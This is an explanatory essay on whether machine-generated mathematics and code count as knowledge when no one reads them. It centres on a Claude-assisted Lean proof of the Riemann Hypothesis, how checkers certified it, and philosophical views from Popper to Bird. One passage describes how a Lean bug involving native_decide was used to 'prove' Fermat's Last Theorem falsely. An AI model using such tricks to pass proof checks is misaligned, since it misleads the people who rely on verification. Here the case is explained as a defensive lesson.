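# Machine-generated knowledge that no human reads or understands

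## What it means for machine knowledge to go unread, unchecked or not understood

Machine-generated knowledge consists of the claims, proofs, programs, predictions and reports that AI systems produce, whether or not a person directed the work. The word "knowledge" is provisional, because people dispute whether all of this output qualifies. People have relied on computed results for as long as computers have existed, and in the 1970s mathematicians were already arguing about a proof of the four-colour theorem that needed a computer to work through its cases. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have increased the quantity of such results and changed their form. They produce whole arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, and whole working programs, much faster than anyone can read them. People accept some of these results even though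 nobody can explain why they are correct. Whether that is a problem is a question for epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and for any profession whose members take formal responsibility for their work.

### How much of it there is

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted a large collection of mathematical papers that an unreleased model had produced. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total, and press figures differ, mainly because outlets counted different things. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families, where a family can include a main result along with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports the 719 manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October over a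 sign error in a proof.

The number of problems solved is harder to determine. The headline of ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) counts each family of results as a solved problem, but the release mixes full solutions with partial progress. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* gives about the most exact version of the claim, that "hundreds" of open problems were solved or significantly advanced. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* of 21 September gives an earlier tally for the same model, "more than 100" long-standing open problems, which doesn't conflict with the October figure.

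OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to get this output, which makes about nine families for every hundred problems. This is not a clean success rate, because the company published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, while experts typically need months or years to review a major result. Nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to Scientific American, as cited by The Indian Express, so for most of them nobody was guiding the argument and learning its plan along the way.

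Software is the other area where the volume is large. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, or added to its working programs, in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and the share is probably much higher now. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they may not be comparable because "merged code" and "new code" can mean different things.

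These numbers measure how much AI wrote, including work that people went through. Pichai added that Google's engineers reviewed and accepted the generated code. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release in August 2026, people prepared manuscripts from the AI's arguments. Even in the October collection, a person edited one of the main papers, on the Riemann zeta function, for readability. Measuring how much goes unread would require knowing the fraction of the output that no person went through, and neither a count of manuscripts nor a percentage of merged code gives that fraction.

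### Four conditions that come apart

Four different things can be missing from a result:

- It is *unread* when no person has gone through its content.
- It is *unchecked* when neither a person nor a machine has tested whether it is correct.
- It is *not understood* when no person can explain why it holds or adapt its reasoning to a new case.
- It is *unowned* when no person or institution answers for it, so that nobody has to correct it or bear the cost if it turns out wrong.

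Readers of a mathematics paper could usually assume that someone had read, checked and understood it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out the long-standing norm that authors understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. (AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, is an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on its release.) Now a person can prompt an AI system for an argument without being able to understand it, verify it or take full responsibility for it.

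This also changes what a reader can infer from a paper. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) describes how one of its two authors was asked in late September 2026 for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author. He came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. A note at the bottom disclosed AI help, but it was so vague that he couldn't tell whether the author had gone through the text line by line or not at all. The paper might have been perfectly correct, but he could no longer presume that somebody had thought it through.

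A result can be *read but not understood*. Hadari and Koberda point out that this happens without any AI, since a mathematician can manipulate symbols and check each step carefully while paying little attention to what they mean. A reader can agree with every line of a long calculation and still have no idea why the answer came out as it did. An engineer can also read a generated bug fix, find every line sensible, and be unable to say why it works.

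Machine knowledge can be *machine-checked but unread*. A machine check is any test of correctness that software runs, such as a test suite, a second AI model or a proof checker. The strictest kind checks a formal proof, which spells out every step so that a program can verify it. Lean is the most widely used language for writing such proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that was about seventeen million lines of Lean. It passed certification a day later, before anyone could have read it.

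About 42% of the main results in the October collection have been formalized in Lean, according to Techno-Science. A person or another program may have checked the other 58% or so by less strict means. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes the repository's notes, according to which the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

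A result can also be *understood in outline but unchecked*. OpenAI published short summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. A specialist who reads one may well see the strategy and be able to say why it ought to work, even though nobody has checked the steps of the full manuscript. An outline can easily hide a sign error. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean proofs. The company also revised fourteen others to repair proofs or clarify conditions.

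OpenAI keeps earlier versions of the papers public and promises quick corrections, so it takes responsibility for at least fixing the collection, including papers that no one at the company can explain. AGMAI advises that a mathematician who fully understands a paper should follow the usual norms of preprint, peer review and talks. For papers "not yet understood by anybody", it says the lab must take responsibility for ensuring that people come to understand them and help pay for that work, while the mathematical community directs it. This is an odd sort of ownership by older standards, because the lab owes people a later explanation, whereas authors used to vouch for their arguments when they published them.

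### What counts as knowing

Epistemology traditionally starts by defining knowledge as justified true belief. A person knows that *p* if *p* is true, the person believes *p*, and the person has good grounds for believing it. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that these conditions aren't sufficient. In a standard example, somebody who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief and decent grounds for it, but doesn't know the time. Philosophers have been revising the definition ever since, but its three parts are still useful for identifying the problem with machine results.

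A theorem is true or false whether or not anyone reads it, but a person has to read at least its statement to believe it. Someone who has read only the statement can believe the theorem because a machine has checked the proof. If nobody has read the statement, the theorem has no believer, unless the machine counts as one.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that nothing in the way a language model generates text separates true continuations from false ones. The model repeatedly samples the next fragment from a probability distribution conditioned on the text so far. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it. They worry less about the systems' mistakes than about their success, which makes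 evaluation optional. They do allow that outside mechanisms can tie the output to the facts, and a proof checker seems a good candidate. If so, their warning applies most to results that are unchecked, and much less to results that are merely unread.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it rests on a lopsided comparison between a person supported by a whole society's instruments and institutions and a model considered without its users or checks. Telescopes and databases are indispensable for producing knowledge, even though a telescope doesn't perceive and a database doesn't remember. Cabitza and Colombo would ask which operation people have delegated to the machine, and who then verifies the result and is accountable for it. This seems right, but it leaves open how much verification is enough.

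The main disagreement about justification is over whether a believer must be able to see the grounds for a belief. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can see why. People with good eyesight are justified in believing what they see without knowing any optics. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI, arguing that a system needs no grasp of truth to produce justified outputs, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. They set aside the scholarly dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs of their own.

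Reliability is a property of a process, so any claim about it has to specify the process. For the October release, that could be the model alone, the model plus OpenAI's selection from 4,000 attempts, or the model plus Lean, and these could have very different error rates. The three withdrawals out of 722 in the first day reflect only the errors people had found and judged fatal by then, so they can't be used to estimate any of these rates.

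Much of what anyone believes rests on testimony, meaning they believe it because a source says so and not because they have seen the reasons. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that this dependence is unavoidable, and Marchal and colleagues likewise start from the premise that no one has the time or capacity to master every subject. A patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a journal, whose editors trust a statistician. Such a chain ordinarily ends with someone who has seen the reasons, but with an unread machine result it ends with software. It is an open question whether this still counts as testimony, since some philosophers hold that testimony requires a speaker who means to inform.

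### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced "epistemic opacity", the standard term for the problem of unseen reasons, in his work on computer simulation. In 2009 he defined a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its output is justified. Opacity is thus relative to a person and a time, so a proof that is opaque to a reader at first may not be opaque to the same reader a few days later.

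Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. A weather simulation with more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime is an example. A process must be very long to be essentially opaque because of length alone. At ten seconds a line, one person could read a formal proof of a million lines in close to a year of eight-hour days. A team could split the work, but then no one member would know all of the proof.

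An AI system's result can be easier to understand than the process that produced it. A language model's computation uses billions of numerical parameters and may well be essentially opaque to everyone, but it can produce a proof of a few pages that a specialist can read in an afternoon. A bare prediction, such as a patient's risk score, comes with no separate argument of this kind, so people who rely on it can judge it only by the track record of the process.

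The word "relevant" in Humphreys's definition of opacity can also be read in two ways. For a formally checked proof, every line could be relevant to the justification, or only the soundness of the checker, the axioms and the exact statement of the theorem. On the narrower reading, a proof of any length stops being opaque once a person has looked over those few things. The definition doesn't settle which reading to take, and much of the disagreement about unread proofs stems from this ambiguity. Even when a proof isn't opaque, a reader can know every step and still not understand why the theorem holds.

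### The four views and what divides them

These distinctions have led to four views. The first is that a result is knowledge if a reliable process produced and checked it, and that a human who goes through it adds nothing essential. The second is that knowledge needs a person who holds it, so an unread theorem is at most something people could come to know. Others accept that machine results can be knowledge but say that understanding is missing, meaning a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. The fourth view is that habitually relying on unexplained results harms people's skills over time, along with their ability to notice when something has gone wrong, even though a single such result may do no damage.

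Some of this is a dispute about what words such as "knowledge" should mean, and more evidence won't end it. But how much each view should worry anyone depends on three questions of fact:

- **Do people come to understand machine results later?** If they mostly do, the loss of understanding is a delay. If new results arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, it could be permanent.
- **Can machine checks replace a human reader?** The case for knowledge without readers leans heavily on a yes, and the answer may differ between a formal proof and a medical report, for which no checker like Lean exists.
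- **Do human reviewers catch the errors?** If reviewers tend to wave through what the machine gives them, then a rule that a person must read everything buys less safety than it seems to.

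## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a seventeen-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof bears on all three questions. Within days, software had checked it about as thoroughly as anyone knows how to, yet Alpöge says he hasn't mastered all the mathematics in it.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a standard estimate. The hypothesis states that every zero has real part exactly ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This is equivalent to saying that the estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is never off by more than a constant multiple of √*x* log *x*. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number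 puzzle & fluid equations* recounts that mathematicians had already confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros fit the hypothesis. Because there are infinitely many zeros, checking them one by one cannot prove it.

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, along with 14 archive files containing 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He didn't publish a conventional paper. The code also proves the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) points out that this result doesn't automatically extend to wider classes of functions.

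thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note at length. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He based the approach on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for an analogue of the hypothesis over function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov had to bound *N*, the number of points on a curve. He built an auxiliary function that vanishes *m* times at each of those points, which is called vanishing with multiplicity *m*. A nonzero function of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted with multiplicity, so *mN* ≤ *d* and therefore *N* ≤ *d*/*m*. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity gives a better bound.

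Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he looked for a realistic setting that resembled it. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function) into another. Each lift imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to *X* should use a chain of √*X* lifts, or a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November.

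IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies higher-rank automorphic forms, the area the theta lifts belong to, as the main gap in Alpöge's knowledge. In a footnote, he says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He says the Lean code should settle any doubt. The code can settle whether the theorem holds, but not whether the summary is accurate, because a proof checker can't check ordinary prose. The account of the theta lifts above is therefore much less certain than the theorem.

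### The four checks

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. The communities applied four criteria from a blog post published on 12 November, eight days before the proof became public. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks and kept a public log.

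They first had to establish that the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib, really is the Riemann Hypothesis. In words, the statement is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the condition stops it from mattering. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* the year before anyone had a proof, so it is very unlikely that somebody tailored it to be easy to prove. In the same project, they also proved Dirichlet's classical theorem about primes, which is decent evidence that the underlying definitions behave as they should.

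The second criterion was that the library compiles, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. Dozens of people reported that it compiled and produced the same "export", a raw file of the proof's logical steps without the source code. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched all 61.5 billion bytes of the export.

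A library can compile without errors and still prove the wrong thing, for example if someone redefined a familiar symbol deep inside its 175,187 files so that a theorem called "Riemann Hypothesis" was about something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the hypothesis and drawing only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. Sutherland made the same comparison for all five of the library's main theorems, which include the generalized versions. He also ran a test with a different statement that is equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a sensible way to look for a mistranslation, because a statement that differed subtly from the hypothesis would probably not connect to its known equivalents.

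Finally, several programs checked the exported proof step by step. Lean's own checker is its kernel, a small piece of code that accepts a step only if the rules of Lean's logic allow it. In Sutherland's runs, con-leche accepted the full proof in about 3 minutes, and nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted it in about 28. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted all the files, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps. The programs checked the export, which is inert data, rather than Alpöge's files because Lean source code can run commands while it compiles, and malicious code might interfere with the checker.

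The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export by 21 November, but according to Sutherland's log, that check was still running on the 22nd. Someone else may have finished it sooner. In any case, the kernel had already accepted every file separately, and the other checkers had accepted the whole export.

### What a passed check guarantees

When a checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms by the rules of Lean's logic, no matter who wrote the proof or how, so nobody has to trust Claude. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that a language model is statistical, while a proof checker follows rules literally. The checker therefore doesn't share the model's tendency to accept an argument because it is plausible, which answers the worry about one computer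 checking another's work. People still have to trust the translation of the conjecture into Lean, the axioms, the checkers and the hardware.

A mistranslated conjecture can still have a valid proof, because the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements" (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). For example, the translation may include a condition that nothing satisfies. The claim "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is provable only because there are no such primes, so its proof is uninformative. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which reports Lean proofs of nine open conjectures, describes a guard against such errors. One AI model translates the Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions to keep any errors, and a second model compares the result with the original conjecture. This is useful, but it replaces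 a human judgement with two fallible machine judgements.

The Riemann Hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because it was famous enough that experts had formalized and vetted its statement in advance. A new theorem usually has no formal statement in Mathlib, so someone has to write one alongside the proof, and it may involve new definitions that also need reading.

**Axioms.** Any proof starts from assumptions, and a dishonest or careless author can slip in an extra one. Sutherland found that Alpöge's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which *Hilbert functions over the exterior algebra and f-vectors in higher rank III* (2026) lists as propositional extensionality, choice and the soundness of quotients. Roughly, they mean that two statements which imply each other count as equal, one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and objects which a mathematician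 has declared equivalent can be treated as the same. Mathematicians use all three routinely, mostly without mentioning them.

A bug from September 2026 shows why the list of axioms matters. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes two conflicting versions of a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. Given an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the fast compiled version returned the whole string. A Lean command called native_decide lets a proof rely on compiled code, so one could prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, and the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel wasn't at fault. The command adds its own axiom, which appears in Lean's list of what the proof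 depends on. Alpöge's theorems have no such axiom, so they can't depend on this bug.

Lean's kernel could have a bug. Independent checkers written in other programming languages are a good defence, since two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake in different code. But they don't help if the fault is in the logic, because every checker that implements Lean's rules faithfully would accept a derivation of any contradiction those rules allow.

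The formal soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron address this by showing that neither checker can accept a false proof, "relative to set theory". If con-leche accepted a false theorem, something would be wrong with set theory, the foundation that most mathematicians already rely on. The soundness proofs cover both the rules of the logic and how the program applies them. (ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof too, but the communities claim it only for con-leche and con-ron in their statement.) The guarantee isn't absolute. Gödel showed that set theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and a program presumably had to check the soundness proofs too. But anyone who doubts Alpöge's theorem on these grounds has to doubt most of the rest of mathematics as well.

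A soundness proof assumes that the hardware runs the program as written, but a processor can make a mistake. This seems the smallest concern, because dozens of computers produced an identical export and several different programs then accepted it. A random fault would have had to affect all of them in a way that happened to hide an error.

Most of the remaining risk is therefore in the translation, which is a single sentence that number theorists can read for themselves. On the narrower reading of Humphreys's definition of opacity, where only the statement, the axioms and the checker are relevant to the justification, people have inspected nearly everything they need to. On the wider reading, the proof was, when it came out, about as opaque as a proof can be.

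### How long the proof is

The best-known figure about the proof, its supposed length of 250,000 pages, comes from a joke. Alpöge explained in his note that he was releasing only Lean code because a written version would be unreadable "slop", and added in a footnote that he had tried anyway and "hit 250,000+ pages". Newspapers reported this as the length of a real draft. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he wrote on X on 23 November that it had been a joke and apologized for the confusion. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated the figure in December.

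The original proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, but the argument can be made much shorter. Alpöge conceded that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude's help, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to follow. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Both prove the same results as the original. On 26 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that he had finished checking the 76,000-line version. The checking software found no errors in it.

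At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 16 years of eight-hour days to read the original, and less than a month to read the compact version. The compact lines may well be denser, so the second figure is probably too low. The length that made the proof unreadable was largely an accident of how Alpöge and Claude had produced it, and removing most of it took five days. The checkers made this safe, because anyone who shortens a formal proof can immediately check whether it still works.

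### Certain but not understood

Mathematicians who have commented tend to be confident in the result but unable to explain it. ENTER.CO reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understands it yet. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain of it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December he was "super excited" to see a solution, although getting it from an AI system struck him as "slightly unsatisfying". Nobody fully understands the proof, he added.

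People understand something about the proof, and neither Litt nor Maynard can mean otherwise. Alpöge can describe its strategy and where it came from, and Rubinstein has drafted an incomplete guide to its ideas. But no one can go through the whole argument and say why each part is there. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that someone who works through an ordinary paper and believes every line should end up with a deep understanding of why the result is true. The computer is "way pickier" than he is, so he expects that the proof would satisfy him too, but he would still have to work through it himself to understand it.

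Hadari and Koberda ask what the mathematical community had acquired at the moment of certification. They answer first that it had gained something substantial, the ability to state publicly its grounds for accepting the theorem. Many published results depend on the hypothesis or its generalized form, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption wherever the version Alpöge proved is enough, without knowing anything about theta lifts. But certification doesn't provide an explanation of why the argument works.

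The Clay Mathematics Institute, which has offered $1 million for a solution since 2000, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. They don't require that anyone understand the proof, perhaps because a proof that no one understood couldn't previously have won general acceptance. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the way to "real understanding will be long and difficult". He told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions are continuing. The BBC also reported that the institute will consider an award only after formal verification is complete, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. It isn't clear what that verification would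 add to the certificate of 21 November.

As of early December 2026, no journal has published a complete human-readable account of the proof. If the institute doesn't count the Lean files as a publication, the two-year wait hasn't started, and the institute can't award the prize before December 2028.

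## The view that knowledge needs no reader

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the classic argument that something can be knowledge before anyone has looked at it in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968). One of his examples was a set of books that a computer had produced. If he was right, the Riemann proof was mathematical knowledge as soon as it existed, whatever anyone later thought of it.

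### Popper's third world

Popper distinguished three "worlds". The first contains physical objects and the second mental states. The third consists of the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments, along with whatever is in books and journals. Someone who says "I know you are trying to provoke me" is reporting a mental state, which belongs to the second world. Examiners who certify that a thesis contributes to knowledge are talking about the third. Popper complained that philosophers from Locke to Russell had studied only the mental kind of knowledge, which he thought irrelevant to science.

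He supported this with a thought experiment about two catastrophes that each destroy all machines and tools, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them. In the first, the libraries and people's capacity to learn from them survive, and civilization recovers after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and recovery takes many millennia. People have lost the same memories in both cases, so the difference must come from what is in the books.

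Someone who thinks knowledge exists only in minds can accept all of this. They can say that a library stores the means of producing knowledge, as a seed bank stores the means of producing crops, and that people regain the knowledge when they read. The people in the first case also have to keep their capacity to learn. If the libraries survived but nobody could ever learn to read the books, civilization would be no better off than if the libraries had burned. So the thought experiment shows that books matter a great deal, but not that their contents are knowledge while unread.

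The computer-produced books are closer to the present problem. Popper imagines a computer that calculates and prints books of logarithm tables to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use. Years may pass before anyone opens one, and many of the figures may never be read. Yet each figure represents a mathematical theorem and, Popper says, contains objective knowledge. He compares the books to a wasps' nest, which is still a nest after the wasps have left. For Popper, marks on paper make a book because somebody *could* understand them. If humanity died out and visitors from space deciphered the tables, the knowledge they found would have existed before they read it.

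For an unread machine result, the argument goes like this:

1. Scientific knowledge consists of theories, problems and arguments, and not of anyone's beliefs about them.
2. A theory or argument belongs to scientific knowledge if somebody could understand it, even if nobody ever does.
3. Somebody could understand the machine's result.
4. So the result is already scientific knowledge.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Popper's third world also contains false theories. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error would belong to it as much as the correct ones. Calling a result knowledge in this sense therefore gives nobody a reason to rely on it. In the ordinary sense, knowledge must also be true, and a reliable process must have produced or checked it. Popper wouldn't have wanted this addition, since he thought scientists make progress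 by eliminating errors and never by justifying theories. He also said it was "of no interest" whether he was entitled to call the figures in the tables knowledge.

### Haack's defence of the knower

Susan Haack rejected the idea that people's beliefs are irrelevant. Her *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject* (1979) grew out of earlier work on fallibilism, the view that anything we believe might turn out to be wrong. Fallibilism seems to conflict with the idea that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning they couldn't have been false. Haack answered that fallibilism is about our liability to error. A person can add two numbers wrongly even though their sum couldn't have been different.

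Popper was a prominent fallibilist, which is awkward for his view that knowledge needs no reader. If fallibilism is a central fact about scientific knowledge, and it concerns people's liability to error, then people can't be irrelevant to the theory of that knowledge. Popper could rightly reply that a theory can fall short of the truth whether or not anyone believes it, but a false sentence in an unopened book hasn't misled anybody. Much of what people want from epistemology is advice about when to believe something, and a theory of knowledge that leaves out believers can't provide it.

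Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, draws on Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, to correct the distortions she sees in Popper. Polanyi held that scientists depend on skills and judgement that they can't fully put into words. If he was right, using a library takes some skill and judgement that the library doesn't contain.

Haack developed another objection in her 1993 book *Evidence and Inquiry*. Popper held that only statements can justify statements, so a scientist's experience of seeing a needle move can cause her to accept a report about it but can't justify the report. Haack replied that this leaves science without a proper connection to the world. Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, takes nearly the opposite view. According to Ross's review *Knowing Science*, Bird holds that evidence in modern science rarely if ever includes reports of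 anyone's perceptions, because instruments and automated analysis do so much of the work.

This dispute matters less for formal proofs, which don't rest on observation, than for a machine-written report on a drug trial, where somebody or something must have observed the patients. In either case, Haack's arguments seem to defeat Popper's claim that the knower is irrelevant, but not his more modest claim that "knowledge" has a useful sense that applies to the contents of books.

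### Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, took up Popper's idea in 1986 and found a practical use for it. He argued that findings published in two sets of papers can together imply something nobody has noticed, because the people who read one set don't read the other. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

Swanson's best-known case concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict, cutting off their blood supply. One group of papers reported that patients with Raynaud's tended to have unusually viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that constricted too readily. Another group reported that eating fish oil reduced blood viscosity, platelet clumping and blood vessel constriction. Swanson put these findings together and proposed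 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and he found no earlier paper that made the connection.

The pattern is that *A* affects *B*, and *B* affects *C*, so *A* may affect *C*. The conclusion is only a "may" because fish oil could change the blood too little to make a difference, or could have some other effect that cancels the benefit. In 1989 a small controlled trial with 32 patients found that fish oil delayed attacks in people with primary Raynaud's syndrome, which has no known underlying disease. It found no such benefit for people whose Raynaud's came from another illness. Swanson's reading had therefore produced a hypothesis that was right for some patients.

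In Popper's sense, medical knowledge in 1985 arguably already included the fact that fish oil helps with Raynaud's, since his third world includes theories that nobody has yet thought of. But researchers did not know it in the ordinary sense, because the hypothesis was untested and people don't automatically know everything that follows from what they know. If they did, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem provable from them.

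If public knowledge can include things that nobody has noticed, an unread machine proof is a much better candidate than the unnoticed connection between two literatures that Swanson found. The proof already states its theorem and gives the argument, whereas somebody had to put the fish-oil papers together before there was a claim to test. Still, Swanson's case suggests that publication alone may achieve little, since the relevant papers were all in libraries and no patient benefited until someone read them together.

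### Social knowing

Popper's objective knowledge has no knower. Bird argues in *Knowing science* (2022) that science aims at knowledge and that the scientific community as a whole has this knowledge. On his view the community can know only what is true, whereas Popper's third world also contains false theories.

Povich reconstructs Bird's account in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. On this reconstruction, a group knows that *p* if *p* is true, the members who need the information can get it, and the group meets three conditions on how it works. It must produce outputs that state something, such as papers, have mechanisms that make those outputs more likely to be true, such as peer review, and use the outputs in its actions or in further inquiry.

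Bird illustrates this with two imaginary scientists. Dr Q. makes a discovery, keeps her results to herself and dies. She knew something that science didn't. Dr N. publishes her result in a reputable journal, and after her death everyone forgets about it. No living person knows it, but Bird says that science still does, because any scientist who needed the result could look it up.

The October collection fits this account unevenly. Its manuscripts state results, and anyone can download them. A Lean proof has passed a very strict filter for falsehoods, but an unformalized manuscript may have passed only OpenAI's own selection, which might not be enough. A paper that nobody builds on hasn't yet been an input to anything, although it belongs to a literature whose papers often are.

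Bird's example also differs from an unread machine result, which no one has ever known. Dr N. understood her result, and presumably a referee read it, so at least one scientist once knew it.

One of Jennifer Lackey's objections to Bird starts from the principle that if you know something, it is rational for you to act as if it is true. A community can act only through its members. If regulators approve a drug whose safety depends on Dr N.'s forgotten finding, and none of them has heard of the finding, they were lucky. Lackey concludes that the community didn't know.

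Povich answers that acting *on* knowledge is different from doing something that happens to fit it. The lucky regulators only did something that happened to fit, and an individual who ignored her own knowledge would be just as irrational. He then describes how a community could act on a finding that no member is aware of. A reliable program searches old papers for results that meet statistical standards and finds Dr N.'s. It passes the result to a second program, which recommends developing a drug, and somebody clicks "approve".

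Lackey's own example of a computer result is closer to an unread machine output, because nobody has been aware of the result. Hiller and Randall (2022) discuss the example at length in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*. The 47 members of a UN population commission each enter data into a computer. The computer works out that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this finding straight to the New York Times. Lackey doubts that the commission has done anything here, just as nobody acts when an automatic door opens. If the members had to vote on funding for programmes for Latinos, the finding would not affect their votes.

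Hiller and Randall reply that a snap vote is the wrong way to test what the commission knows. They compare the commission to a navy ship whose crew members each know one piece of information about its position. None of them could say where the ship is, but together they still steer it correctly. The commission could likewise decide in advance that funding will go up if the computer finds a rising birth rate. The finding would then determine what the commission does, even though no member knows it.

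This reply seems to work, but only because people decided beforehand what should happen when the computer gave a certain answer. A formally checked theorem that software uses in later proofs would meet this standard fairly well, but a manuscript in an online folder that no person or program consults would not.

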